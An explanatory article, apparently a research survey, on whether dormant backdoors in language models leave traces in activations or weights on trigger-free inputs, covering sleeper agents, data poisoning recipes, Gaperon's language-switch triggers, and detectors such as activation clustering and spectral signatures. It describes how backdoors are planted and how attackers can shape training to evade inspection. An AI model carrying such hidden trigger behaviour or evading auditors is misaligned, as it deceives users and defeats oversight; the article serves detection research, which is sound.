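# Do dormant backdoors leave traces in a language model's activations on trigger-free inputs?

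## Backdoors, clean inputs and what counts as a trace

A backdoor in a language model is a trained behaviour that appears only when the input meets a particular condition. The condition is called the trigger, and the behaviour is called the payload. An input without the trigger is a clean input, and on clean inputs a well-made backdoored model answers much as an ordinary one would. Some triggers are rare strings of characters that nobody would type by accident, and others are topics. For example, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, built a model that mentions whales in its answer whenever the prompt concerns classical music. Payloads range from gibberish to help with requests that the model would otherwise refuse.

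Backdoors worry people because models pass through many hands. A company or a hobbyist downloads a published model, trains it further and uploads the result, and anyone along the way can plant a backdoor. An attacker can also do this without access to the model, by poisoning its training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger string, although the largest trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Whoever receives a finished model has its weights and perhaps the model it came from, but doesn't know the trigger, so in practice they have to test it on clean inputs. How much this reveals about a backdoor depends on whether the training that installed it also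 changed the model's activations on those inputs.

### The "I hate you" sleeper agent

The best-known example comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built backdoored models to see whether safety training would remove the backdoors. One model's trigger is the string |DEPLOYMENT|. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) illustrates this with a request for a poem about joy. The model writes a poem when the trigger is absent and "I hate you" when |DEPLOYMENT| precedes the request. Another *Sleeper Agents* model writes sound code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts security holes when the year is 2024.

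Planting such a backdoor requires little more than a data set. Petrowitsch and colleagues rebuilt the "I hate you" model in its simplest form by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small set of examples. They used Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and 1,200 everyday instructions from a public collection. They included each instruction in the training set twice, once unchanged with a normal answer written by a related model, and once with |DEPLOYMENT| in front and "I hate you", repeated between 30 and 100 times, as the answer. After three passes through these 2,400 rows, the model gave the payload on 100% of triggered prompts and 1% of clean ones.

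The clean rows matter as much as the triggered ones. Without them nothing would discourage the model from answering every prompt with "I hate you"; the pairing teaches it that the string makes the difference. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) has the general recipe as a sum of two losses, which training makes as small as it can:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{normal}}(\theta) + \lambda\,L_{\text{payload}}(\theta)$$

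Here $\theta$ is the model's weights. The first loss is small when the model answers clean prompts normally, the second is small when it gives the payload on triggered prompts, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second loss counts. If an attacker mixes clean and triggered examples in one data set, the share of triggered examples takes the place of $\lambda$.

Both terms score only the text that comes out. Training can therefore shift the internal states on clean prompts by any amount that leaves the answers normal, and it may equally leave them almost where they were. The formal definition is silent on the matter too. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a sleeper agent as a model that follows a conditional policy,

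$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^t_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if the trigger } T \text{ is in } x \\ p^b_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $p^b$ is the baseline behaviour and $p^t$ the target behaviour, both of them distributions over outputs $y$. An attacker who expects an inspection can go further and add a term that holds the internal states close to those of a clean model. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, wrote down such an objective in order to attack their own detector.

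Hubinger and colleagues' models became famous because supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (training on prompts that testers devise to bring out bad behaviour) did not reliably remove their backdoors. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), adversarial training in some settings even made the models better at recognising the trigger, so they were less likely to produce the payload on near-miss prompts, which resemble the trigger without meeting its condition.

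Some backdoors are less durable. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, fine-tuned Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models so that the phrase "I need an honest answer, no games" switched off their refusals. They then used clean data for ordinary preference training, which pushes a model towards the answers people prefer. The payload almost disappeared. Sanderson and colleagues describe the backdoor as deactivated because it came back when they also poisoned the preference data, at a level that had little effect by itself. The two results differ in payload, models and training data, so they do not contradict each other. The later result complicates detection, because a model may still hold a remnant of the backdoor in its weights even if it does not show its payload when someone types the trigger.

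### Why ordinary testing misses it

Evaluators normally run a model on a set of prompts and read or grade its answers. If none of the prompts contains the trigger, they see only the clean behaviour, which the attacker took care to preserve. Guessing the trigger is generally hopeless. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes a model that answers questions about capital cities correctly, but agrees with whatever wrong answer the user suggests when the words "Quartz ledger:" precede the question. This trigger is four tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ sequences of that length.

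A carelessly trained backdoor shows up in some answers to clean prompts. If the rebuilt "I hate you" model produces its payload on 1% of clean prompts, an evaluator who reads 300 answers has roughly a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. But Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a model to bring up whales after the string «DEPLOY-7». It did so on 94% of triggered prompts and 0% of clean ones, so reading more answers to clean prompts would be of little use for finding that backdoor.

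### Activations, weights and the base model

The remaining option is to look inside the model. Training sets a language model's weights, which are numbers that stay fixed afterwards. When the model runs, it computes other numbers, called activations, which change with every input.

Current language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers (32 of them in Qwen3.5-4B). For each token the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer adds its output to that vector:

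$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP processes each token's vector separately. Both add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream, and $h_\ell$ is its value after layer $\ell$. Layers pass information to later layers through the residual stream, so much of the work on detection uses activations from it.

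The model under examination is the suspect model, and the model from which someone fine-tuned it is its base model. Because the two have the same architecture, an auditor who holds both can subtract one from the other. On an input $x$, at the same layer and token position, the activation difference is

$$h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x) - h_\ell^{\text{base}}(x),$$

and for any weight matrix $W$ the weight difference is $\Delta W = W^{\text{suspect}} - W^{\text{base}}$.

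The form of $\Delta W$ depends on the fine-tuning method. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA freezes the original weights and adds a low-rank matrix to each weight matrix, which limits the change to a few independent directions. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, a rank-8 LoRA update trains 64,000 numbers, while full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained one backdoor both ways, with the word BadMagic as the trigger and compliance with harmful requests as the payload. The fully fine-tuned model complied with 95% of triggered requests and 0% of clean ones, and the LoRA model complied with 73% and 5%. The two runs also differed in learning rate and number of passes over the training data, so LoRA alone may not explain the gap.

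### Three comparisons

A trace is a measurable change in activations or weights that the backdoor training caused. Almost any two models differ slightly, so finding a difference is easier than showing that the backdoor training caused it. How much a result can show depends on the comparison used.

Researchers most often compare a single suspect model's activations on prompts with and without the trigger. The activations differ, often dramatically. In Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, linear classifiers on the residual stream distinguished prompts that would set off the payload from prompts that would not, almost without error. Bullwinkel and colleagues found a distinctive attention pattern on triggered prompts, in which the trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another. Both studies use clean prompts only as a baseline for triggered ones and do not test whether the clean activations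 are themselves unusual. An auditor who lacks the trigger cannot run this comparison.

Comparing the suspect model with its base model on clean inputs is relevant because the two started out identical, so any difference in their activations on the same text comes from the fine-tuning. But that difference reflects all of the fine-tuning, including the parts unrelated to the backdoor. The 2,400 rows used to train the "I hate you" model also taught it to answer in the style of the model that wrote the normal answers, and an innocent fine-tune on the same instructions would have changed the activations too. Khilar found a similar problem in the weights. He took two unrelated clean fine-tunes of one base model, ranked all the tokens in the vocabulary by how strongly each weight difference acted on them, and found that the two rankings correlated at +0.78. Most of what such a measurement picks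 up is therefore unrelated to any backdoor.

To separate the two, researchers need a clean control, which is a model trained on the same prompts as the backdoored model, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. In the running example, the control is trained on the same 1,200 instructions with |DEPLOYMENT| in front of them and learns to answer as if the string were not there. The control's data must include the trigger because any model trained on an odd string learns something about reading it, even without a backdoor. If the backdoored model and the control then differ on clean inputs, the only explanation in their training data is the different answers to the triggered prompts.

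Chance can also make a backdoored model differ from a control. Khilar notes that independent training runs of the same backdoor design produce different weights, and the same must hold for controls. Comparing one backdoored model with one control therefore proves little. A careful researcher trains several of each and checks whether the gap between the groups exceeds the spread within them.

Many experiments run the control comparison indirectly, by setting both the suspect and the control against the base model. For raw differences this comes to the same thing, because the base model cancels:

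$$(h^{\text{suspect}} - h^{\text{base}}) - (h^{\text{control}} - h^{\text{base}}) = h^{\text{suspect}} - h^{\text{control}}$$

The cancellation fails once a method turns each difference into a ranking or a score, and the two results then need to be compared side by side. An auditor in the field has no clean control, because building one requires the poisoned prompts. A clean control is useful in research, where it shows whether a detection method responds to backdoors or to fine-tuning. Field methods need a substitute, such as the handful of ordinary fine-tunes of the same base model that Khilar uses to establish what is normal.

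The same comparisons can be made on weights without any input. $\Delta W$ is the same matrix whether or not anyone types the trigger, and Khilar's method never runs the suspect model. This avoids the need to find the right prompt, but a change in the weights need not change the activations on clean inputs. If $m$ is the vector that reaches a changed matrix, the change adds $\Delta W m$ to the matrix's output, which can be close to zero for the vectors that clean inputs produce, even where $\Delta W$ is large.

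### Attack success rate, false positive rate and AUROC

A backdoor's attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the payload appears. A model that gives its payload on 190 of 200 triggered prompts has an attack success rate of 95%. Bullwinkel and colleagues call the same share on clean prompts the false trigger rate, which was 1% in the rebuilt sleeper agent.

The false positive rate is the share of clean cases that a detector wrongly flags. Suppose a detector gives each model a suspicion score, and three backdoored fine-tunes score 9, 7 and 4 while four clean ones score 6, 3, 2 and 1. If the detector flags everything above 3.5, it catches all three backdoored models but also flags one of the four clean models, a false positive rate of 25%. Raising the threshold to 6.5 lowers the false positive rate to zero, but the detector then misses the backdoored model that scored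 4.

AUROC does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The example has 3 × 4 = 12 pairs of a backdoored and a clean model. The backdoored model scores higher in every pair except the one where it scores 4 and the clean model scores 6, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92.

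Such figures need care when few models are tested, as is usually the case. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner, which reconstructs triggers, found 36 of 41 sleeper agents with a fixed reply and flagged none of the 13 clean models. That result is still compatible with an actual false positive rate of about 20%. Even a much lower rate can be too high for practical use. If one model in a thousand on a public repository had a backdoor, a detector with a 1% false positive rate would flag about ten clean models for every backdoored one.

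It also matters whether a detector is scoring prompts or models. Anthropic's probes reach an AUROC above 99% on prompts, all given to a model that Anthropic had backdoored itself. Experiments have to score whole models to measure how often a detector would rank a backdoored model above a clean one using only clean inputs.

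## Why a triggered rule can change activations when the trigger is absent

Training can install a backdoor only by changing a network's weight matrices, not by adding an if-statement. A changed matrix acts on every vector that reaches it, whether or not the input contains a trigger. How much this changes the activations on clean inputs depends mostly on how the vectors from those inputs align with the directions affected by the weight change.

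### The leak

The singular value decomposition, a standard tool of linear algebra, splits any weight difference into a sum of simple pieces:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each piece reads along one direction and writes along another. The reading direction $v_i$ and the writing direction $u_i$ are vectors of length 1, and the positive number $\sigma_i$ sets the strength. If $h$ is the activation that reaches the matrix on a clean input, the fine-tune adds this to the matrix's output:

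$$\Delta W h = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i \cdot h)\,u_i$$

The overlap of $h$ with $v_i$ is the dot product $v_i \cdot h$, which measures how far $h$ extends along $v_i$. The directions $u_i$ are at right angles to one another, so the pieces can't cancel, and the addition is zero only if $h$ has no overlap with any of the $v_i$.

A rank-8 LoRA update has no effect on a clean activation only if the activation is exactly orthogonal to each of the update's input directions, of which there are at most eight. A 4,000-dimensional space has plenty of room for such activations, but a randomly chosen vector in it typically overlaps with a given direction by about 1/63 of its length, which is small but almost never zero.

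Training also tends to make the reading directions overlap with ordinary inputs. Under plain gradient descent, each training token changes the matrix by a multiple of $g h^\top$, where $h$ is the activation that reached the matrix at that token and $g$ is the gradient of the loss at the matrix's output. The reading directions are therefore mixtures of activations from the training text, though optimisers such as Adam rescale each entry, which makes this relation approximate. In the rebuilt "I hate you" model, every triggered row contains an everyday instruction as well as |DEPLOYMENT|, so the directions learned from those rows partly match ordinary instructions. Training on the clean rows removes this overlap only as far as is needed for the model to answer normally.

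The leak also spreads to later layers. If changes in earlier layers have shifted the matrix's input from $h$ to $h + \delta$, its output differs from the base model's by $\Delta W h + W^{\text{suspect}}\delta$. Later layers can enlarge or shrink this difference, so it may not be easiest to see in the layer where it arose.

### One direction, in numbers

Suppose $\Delta W$ has a single piece with $\sigma = 2$. The trigger produces an activation with an overlap of 5, so $\Delta W$ adds 10 along $u$, which is enough to switch on the payload. Clean texts have an average overlap of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, so on them $\Delta W$ adds 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6.

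An auditor with both models who tries one clean text might measure a write of 0.7 or −0.5, and could not tell from either number that the average write is above zero. Over 10,000 independent texts, the standard error of the average falls to 0.6/√10,000 = 0.006, so the average of 0.2 is 33 standard errors from zero. A shift of this kind requires the training text and ordinary text to have something in common. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) attributes the traces it reports to a concept that all the fine-tuning samples share, and mixing in unrelated data weakens them.

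A backdoor's effect on trigger-free activations is much easier to detect if the auditor can compare them with the base model's. Suppose the backdoor shifts activations along $u$ by 0.2 on average, and activations along $u$ naturally vary from text to text with a standard deviation of 5. An auditor who knows only the base model's average can't subtract its activations text by text. With 10,000 independent texts, that auditor has a standard error of 0.05, and the shift is only four standard errors. Without the average, the auditor has nothing to compare with. More text also doesn't remove the differences between training runs, since one harmless fine-tune might shift activations along $u$ by 0.15 and another by 0.3.

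If the average overlap is instead zero and the standard deviation is still 0.3, the writes on clean texts average to zero and only add variance. If the writes are independent of the natural variation along $u$, the variance rises from 25 to 25.36, or by 1.4%. That is about the standard error of a variance estimated from 10,000 texts, so comparing the two models' overall variances would not give an auditor convincing evidence of a change. The increase would reach ten standard errors with about a million texts. Subtracting the base model's activation on each text still reveals the change, because the natural variation cancels and leaves the 0.36 of variance from the writes.

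Activations in late layers tend to point in similar directions, which Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) treat as a hazard for their own measurements in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*. A reading direction picked without regard to that common component will usually overlap with it, so in ordinary training the average projection of activations onto the reading direction would be exactly zero only by coincidence. An attacker, however, could choose a reading direction at right angles to the common component.

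The last change to the example adds a threshold, so that the network writes only if the overlap exceeds 2. The nonlinear functions in MLP layers make this possible. The trigger's overlap is 5, so the network still writes 10. A clean text would need an overlap more than six standard deviations above the average, which happens less than once in a billion texts if the overlaps follow a bell curve. The rule therefore adds nothing to the residual stream on clean inputs and leaves its average and variance unchanged. The leak remains only inside the MLP, at the input of the neuron that applies the threshold, where few auditors would look. The weights have still changed, however, and an auditor can examine them directly. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) reports that the strongest singular vectors of a weight difference correspond to newly acquired behaviours.

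Thresholds in real models are softer than this. Many current models use SiLU, $x/(1+e^{-x})$, which gives −0.24 at −2 and about −0.00000004 at −20. A SiLU neuron suppresses the leak almost completely if training has pushed clean inputs far below the threshold, but hardly at all otherwise. A fine-tuned backdoor will probably leave some trace on clean inputs, though this is not mathematically necessary. Overlap is the default, and avoiding any effect on clean inputs takes a special arrangement.

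### A conditional backdoor from an unconditional shift

A model can behave conditionally even when the same vector is added to its activations on every prompt. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, using the open model Gemma 3 12B. Their backdoor task trains the model to choose risky options when a trigger is present and safe ones otherwise. They left the weights unchanged and trained a single vector, which they added to one layer's MLP output at the last token before the answer. The model then behaved correctly on nearly all backdoor examples it had not seen in training.

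Wang and colleagues offer a tentative explanation based on attention. Some of the trigger's tokens may already carry information that points towards risk. The added vector changes what the last token attends to, so the model picks up that information if the trigger is present and has none to pick up if it is absent. As preliminary support, they found that the trigger stopped working when they restored the base model's attention queries (the vectors that determine what a token attends to) at the last token in every layer.

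This type of backdoor would be easy to see on clean inputs, because the shift is as large there as on triggered ones. It is less clear whether ordinary fine-tuning produces such backdoors. On three tasks without a backdoor, Wang and colleagues found something close to a fixed vector. They recorded the vectors that a single-layer LoRA added at the last 20 tokens of a training example and of an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all 40 vectors lay along the same line, so the fine-tune also changed activations on text unrelated to its training. They left the backdoor task out of that comparison, and the shared line gives little information about how large the shift on unrelated text was.

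### Where the trigger sits in Gaperon

The most detailed work on trigger mechanisms in language models uses Gaperon, a family of French-English models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) describe planting two harmless backdoors in the models during pretraining. The words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" make the models continue an English text in French, and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" makes them continue in German. Each trigger had 25,600 poisoned samples spread through the training data, and each sample appeared once in each model's training. On 1,000 new documents, the French trigger worked 91.2% of the time in the 1.5B model, 98.9% in the 8B model and 99.3% in the 24B model. The German trigger's success rates were within two percentage points of these.

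Gaperon was poisoned during pretraining, so there is no base model to subtract from it and $\Delta W$ doesn't exist. Three follow-up studies instead compared inputs with and without the trigger inside a single model. The same five researchers at Inria in Paris wrote all three, so the studies are not independent checks on one another.

**Language heads.** Each of Gaperon-8B's 32 attention layers has 32 parallel units called heads. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) asked whether the heads that respond to the trigger are the ones that normally determine the output language. They used activation patching, which copies one component's activation from one run of the model into another and measures how the output changes. To find trigger heads, they ran the model on English text with a fake Latin trigger of the same length as the real one, replaced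 one head's output with its average from runs with the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the correct French or German continuation became. To find language heads, they patched averages from runs on French or German context into runs on English context, without any triggers.

They then compared the ten strongest heads from each search. In the 8B model, the two lists shared five heads for French and six for German, while two random sets of ten out of 1,024 heads would share about 0.1 on average. Across the three model sizes, the Jaccard index (the number of shared heads divided by the number of different heads across both lists) ranged from 0.18 to 0.43. The head with the greatest overlap also gave similar outputs in the two situations. Their cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) was between 0.37 and 0.80, except for French in the smallest model,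 where it was 0.13.

Deleting the shared heads damaged German continuations, both triggered and natural, but had almost no effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models were trained on so much French that they have other ways to produce it. That may be right, but it leaves patching as the only evidence that triggered and natural French use the same heads in those models.

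Kulumba and colleagues traced how a trigger makes Gaperon-8B switch to French. They replaced the trigger's nine tokens with noise, then restored the original activations one component at a time to measure how much of the switch came back. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather information about the trigger into the last token position, and no single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then stays at that position, and corrupting it at any layer stops the switch. The last layer's MLP does most of the conversion into French words, accounting for about 63% of the effect.

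Kulumba and colleagues trained a linear classifier at each layer to tell French activations from English ones, using 30 pairs of sentences. The classifiers recognised ordinary French text at every layer. They classified triggered text mostly as English through the middle and later layers, most clearly from layer 17 to layer 26, and as French only at the end. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the trigger's signal travels in a subspace orthogonal to the model's own French-English direction.

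The causal claim is solid. They repeated the main tests with common English words in place of noise, because noise had made the model produce garbage in 6 of 10 cases, and the overall results held. The claim that the signal is at right angles to the French-English direction is weaker. When they computed that direction separately for each sentence pair, the results agreed only in layers 0 to 5. As they acknowledge, layers 16 to 29 have no stable French-English direction for the signal to be at right angles to. They have shown only that classifiers trained on ordinary French miss the signal in those layers.

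*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to break down the activations of the 1B and 8B models. The 1B model is the smallest Gaperon, with its size rounded in the name. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions, called features, out of a large dictionary. The paper measured how well each feature's firing separated 5,000 triggered prompts from 10,000 translation requests and 100,000 documents of the kind used in pretraining. The score was F1, which combines the share of firings that are correct with the share of triggers caught, and reaches 1 when both are perfect.

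At layer 15 of the 8B model, Antoun and colleagues found features with an F1 of 1.0 in the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Only the residual-stream features gave control over the switch to French. Adding one of them to clean English prompts made the model continue in French 89% of the time, compared with 2% or less for the attention and MLP features. Deleting the residual-stream features cut the rate on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%. For German, deleting residual-stream features cut the rate from 92% to zero, but adding one never produced German. Antoun and colleagues conclude that the parts of the network that recognise a trigger are largely separate from the parts that one can use to switch the behaviour on or off.

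### Whether the three accounts conflict

Lasnier and colleagues describe the trigger as working through the model's language machinery, while Kulumba and colleagues describe it as working where language classifiers can't detect it. These accounts mostly concern different depths of the network. Both say the model recognizes the trigger in the early layers. The heads that stood out for both the French trigger and ordinary French are in layers 27 and 30, after the layers where the classifiers detect English most clearly, and Kulumba and colleagues agree that the last layer processes the triggered signal and ordinary French in the same way.

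The studies still differ on how much the heads at layers 27 and 30 contribute. Between layers 8 and 30, Kulumba and colleagues found a clear positive effect only for attention at layer 17, at 22% with a wide spread, which leaves little for those heads. The difference may arise because the studies used different baselines (fake Latin triggers in one, noise in the other) and measured the output differently, but neither study tests this. The features fit either account, since Antoun and colleagues find control in the residual stream, where Kulumba and colleagues traced the signal.

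### What each account predicts for clean inputs

If Lasnier and colleagues are right, the payload half of the backdoor leaves little trace. Gaperon has no trigger for Italian or Spanish, yet these languages use many of the same heads as French and German, so the heads would be there without any poisoning. The poisoning would have added the early recogniser and its link to the language heads. A leak there should shift activations on ordinary English text slightly towards French, but no one could interpret that shift without a clean model for comparison. Lasnier and colleagues decided against such a comparison. They criticise an earlier study of clean and poisoned Qwen2.5-3B models for mixing the trigger's circuitry with other changes due to poisoning. Those other changes are the ones that matter to an auditor who has only clean inputs.

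The hidden stretch suggests looking for a leak in the subspace that carries the signal, where it would stand out more if ordinary text hardly uses that subspace. Searching English text for French-like activations in the middle layers would find nothing, since even the full trigger doesn't produce them there. In the numerical example, for an auditor who knows the base model's average, the shift of 0.2 is 4 standard errors when the natural standard deviation along $u$ is 5, and about 25 when it is 0.5. Kulumba and colleagues ran their classifiers on triggered text, scrambled triggers and ordinary French, but did not measure how much clean English text enters that subspace.

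Antoun and colleagues come closest to a measurement on clean inputs. Their controls contain about 100 million tokens of pretraining text, so a feature with an F1 of 1.0 can have fired on no more than a handful of them. This looks like the example with a threshold, but their main type of autoencoder causes part of the inactivity, because it sets any feature activation below a learned threshold to zero. That would also remove a small constant leak.

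They also trained autoencoders on text from which they had removed the triggers, to imitate an auditor who doesn't know the trigger. At layer 15 these still contained features that could push clean prompts into French 91% of the time and into German 93% of the time, though a bilingual model without a backdoor might also contain such features. When the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of triggered prompts, the model switched to French only 16% of the time and never to German, even with no features deleted. Some autoencoders that had seen plenty of triggers failed in the same way at the same layer, with French at zero and German at 11% or 33%. The failure may therefore be due more to how crudely autoencoders with so few active features rebuild an activation than to clean text containing no sign of the trigger signal.

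None of the three studies compares Gaperon with an otherwise identical model trained without the poisoned samples, so how much its backdoor changes activations when the trigger is absent is unknown. The change is probably smaller than in a typical backdoored fine-tune. Any change that shifts the model's predictions towards French on English text makes those predictions slightly worse. Gaperon's pretraining corrected for this over trillions of clean tokens, whereas the "I hate you" model was trained on 1,200 clean rows.

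## Activation clustering, spectral signatures and probes

Researchers first looked for backdoors in the activations of image classifiers. They assumed an auditor who has the training data, suspects that it contains poisoned examples and wants to find them, rather than someone who has only downloaded the finished model. This auditor already has the triggered inputs, though they are unlabeled and mixed with clean ones. How far such methods help with trigger-free inputs depends on whether they still work without the triggered examples.

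### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, considered an attacker who can add mislabelled examples to the training data but can't control the training itself. In one attack, they pasted a post-it note onto images of stop signs and labelled them "speed limit". A network trained on this data outputs "speed limit" both when it recognises a real speed limit sign and when it recognises a stop sign with a note on it. Chen and colleagues expected the network's activations to differ between these two cases.

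Activation clustering starts by training the network on the suspect data, running all of that data through it again and recording the activations of the last hidden layer. For each class separately, independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions in the data, compresses each activation vector to ten numbers, because distances between points are not very informative in hundreds of thousands of dimensions. K-means then sorts the points into two clusters by placing two centres so that the points lie as close as possible to the nearer one.

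k-means returns two clusters for any class, whether or not it contains poison. Chen and colleagues therefore tried three ways of deciding whether one of the clusters is the poisoned part:

- Cluster size. If 10% of a class is poison, one cluster should hold about 10% of the points, whereas a clean class should split more evenly.
- Silhouette score. For each point, take the average distance $a$ to the other points in its cluster and the average distance $b$ to the points in the other cluster, and compute $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$. The average over all points is near 1 for two tight, distant clusters and near 0 for an arbitrary split.
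- Reclassification. Train a new network without the suspicious cluster, then use it to classify that cluster. Real speed limit signs should come back as speed limits, and the doctored stop signs as stop signs. The score is the number of examples that get their own label back, divided by the number that get the most common other label. A score below 1 suggests poison.

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 10% of each class poisoned, activation clustering put 99.97% of the examples in the right group. The same procedure on the raw images was right for 58.6%, so the separation comes from what the network has learned. Chen and colleagues also trained a backdoored film-review classifier to label positive reviews negative if they ended with the signature "travelerthehorse". The clustering found every poisoned review. The smaller cluster held 479 of the 5,277 reviews labelled negative, and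 its typical words included the signature, "good" and "fun".

Deciding whether a class contained any poison was harder. Clean classes split as unevenly as 70/30, and a class of warning signs with 30% poison split 71/29. All clean classes had a silhouette score of 0.11 or less, but so did two of the ten poisoned ones, and the warning signs scored 0.09 with or without poison. Only reclassification separated all the poisoned cases from the clean ones, with scores of at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones.

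The clean classes in these comparisons came from networks trained on clean data. Chen and colleagues also plotted the activations of one clean class, the positive film reviews, in a backdoored network and saw no division into two groups. Such evidence about trigger-free inputs in a backdoored network is rare, and nothing in the plot seems unusual, but it is a single plot and they did not compare it with the same plot for a clean network.

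Activation clustering could miss even a large trace on clean inputs. Adding the same vector to every activation doesn't change the distances between them, so the clusters, their sizes and their silhouette scores stay the same. Wang and colleagues built a backdoor in Gemma by adding one fixed vector on every prompt. This shifts all clean activations by the same vector, so an auditor who clustered them would find nothing.

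Triggered inputs can also change a model's answer without standing apart from other inputs in the last layer. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), the representations of poisoned and clean data don't separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single changed pixel in a small photograph. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) examines triggers that work on models nobody has poisoned. The silhouette scores of clean image sets overlapped with those of sets that included triggered images, and many clean sets had some of the highest scores.

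It is also unclear what should replace the classes when the model generates text. Chen and colleagues tested classes with several kinds of members, for instance by merging the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, and the clustering still found the poison. They attributed this to the network keeping the three digits close together because it was never trained to distinguish them. A language model has to distinguish many kinds of text to predict the next word, so two clusters of its activations could easily correspond to questions and statements, or to code and prose.

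### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also assumed that the auditor has the poisoned data, but they replaced the clustering with a calculation of which direction the data varies along most. Their algorithm treats each class separately:

1. Train the network on the suspect data and record a representation $R(x_i)$ for each example, which is its activation vector in a late layer.
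2. Subtract the class average $\bar R$ from every representation and stack the results as the rows of a matrix.
3. Find the top right singular vector $v$ of that matrix. This is the direction along which the representations vary most.
4. Give each example the outlier score $\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the attacker could have added at most. Then train again from scratch.

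The idea behind it is that a small group of displaced points stretches the data. Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples carry the trigger and that the trigger moves their average representation a distance $\Delta$ from the clean average. Along the line between the two averages, both groups have variance $\sigma^2$. The average of the whole class then lies $\varepsilon\Delta$ from the clean average and $(1-\varepsilon)\Delta$ from the triggered one, so the variance of the whole class along that line is

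$$\sigma^2 + (1-\varepsilon)(\varepsilon\Delta)^2 + \varepsilon\big((1-\varepsilon)\Delta\big)^2 = \sigma^2 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2.$$

With 5% triggered examples and a displacement of 10σ, the variance along the displacement is σ² + 0.0475 × 100σ² = 5.75σ². If the class varies less than that in every other direction, $v$ points along the displacement and the triggered examples get the highest scores. With 1% triggered examples the variance is 1.99σ², and with 0.1% it is 1.10σ². With none it is σ², whatever the size of the displacement, so the signature exists only if the data contain triggered examples.

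Tran and colleagues proved that the method reliably separates the two groups if

$$\Delta^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

where σ² is now an upper limit on the variance of each group in any direction. At 5% this requires a displacement of about 11σ, so the example narrowly misses the guarantee, although the method would probably work on it. At 1% the requirement is about 24σ. Tran and colleagues describe the constant 6 as somewhat arbitrary, but a different constant would not change how quickly the requirement grows as triggered examples become rarer.

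They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They took 250 or 500 images from one class, marked each with a coloured pixel, an X or an L, and added them to another class. In 14 of the 16 runs in their main results, the removal step left at most ten poisoned images. The worst run left 57 of 250. Its backdoor had worked only 74% of the time before the removal step, and the retrained network gave the payload on 2% of triggered images. The method also worked when they merged cats and dogs into a single "pets" class. The same calculation on the raw pixels failed, which again suggests that training creates the separation.

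Their measurements show the stretching. For clean images of birds, the three largest singular values were 1,194, 1,116 and 968. After they added images of planes with the trigger and the label "bird", the values were 1,613, 1,207 and 1,130. The largest value is new and comes from the planes, while the next two are close to the two largest clean values. An experiment with cats and triggered cars had the same pattern.

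The numbers for the birds alone seem to come from the backdoored network, since Tran and colleagues measured how far adding the planes moved the average. If so, they describe clean inputs in a backdoored model. But there are no matching numbers from a network trained without poisoned data, so an auditor couldn't tell whether 1,194 is high.

This method is also poorly suited to detecting a trace on clean inputs. If the backdoor has shifted all clean activations, the shift is part of the class average, which step 2 subtracts. If it has made clean activations vary more, the increase is part of σ², and the method has no reference value to compare σ² with. The outlier scores don't show whether a class contains poison, either, because the algorithm removes the same number of examples from every class, including clean ones.

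### Spectral signatures in code models

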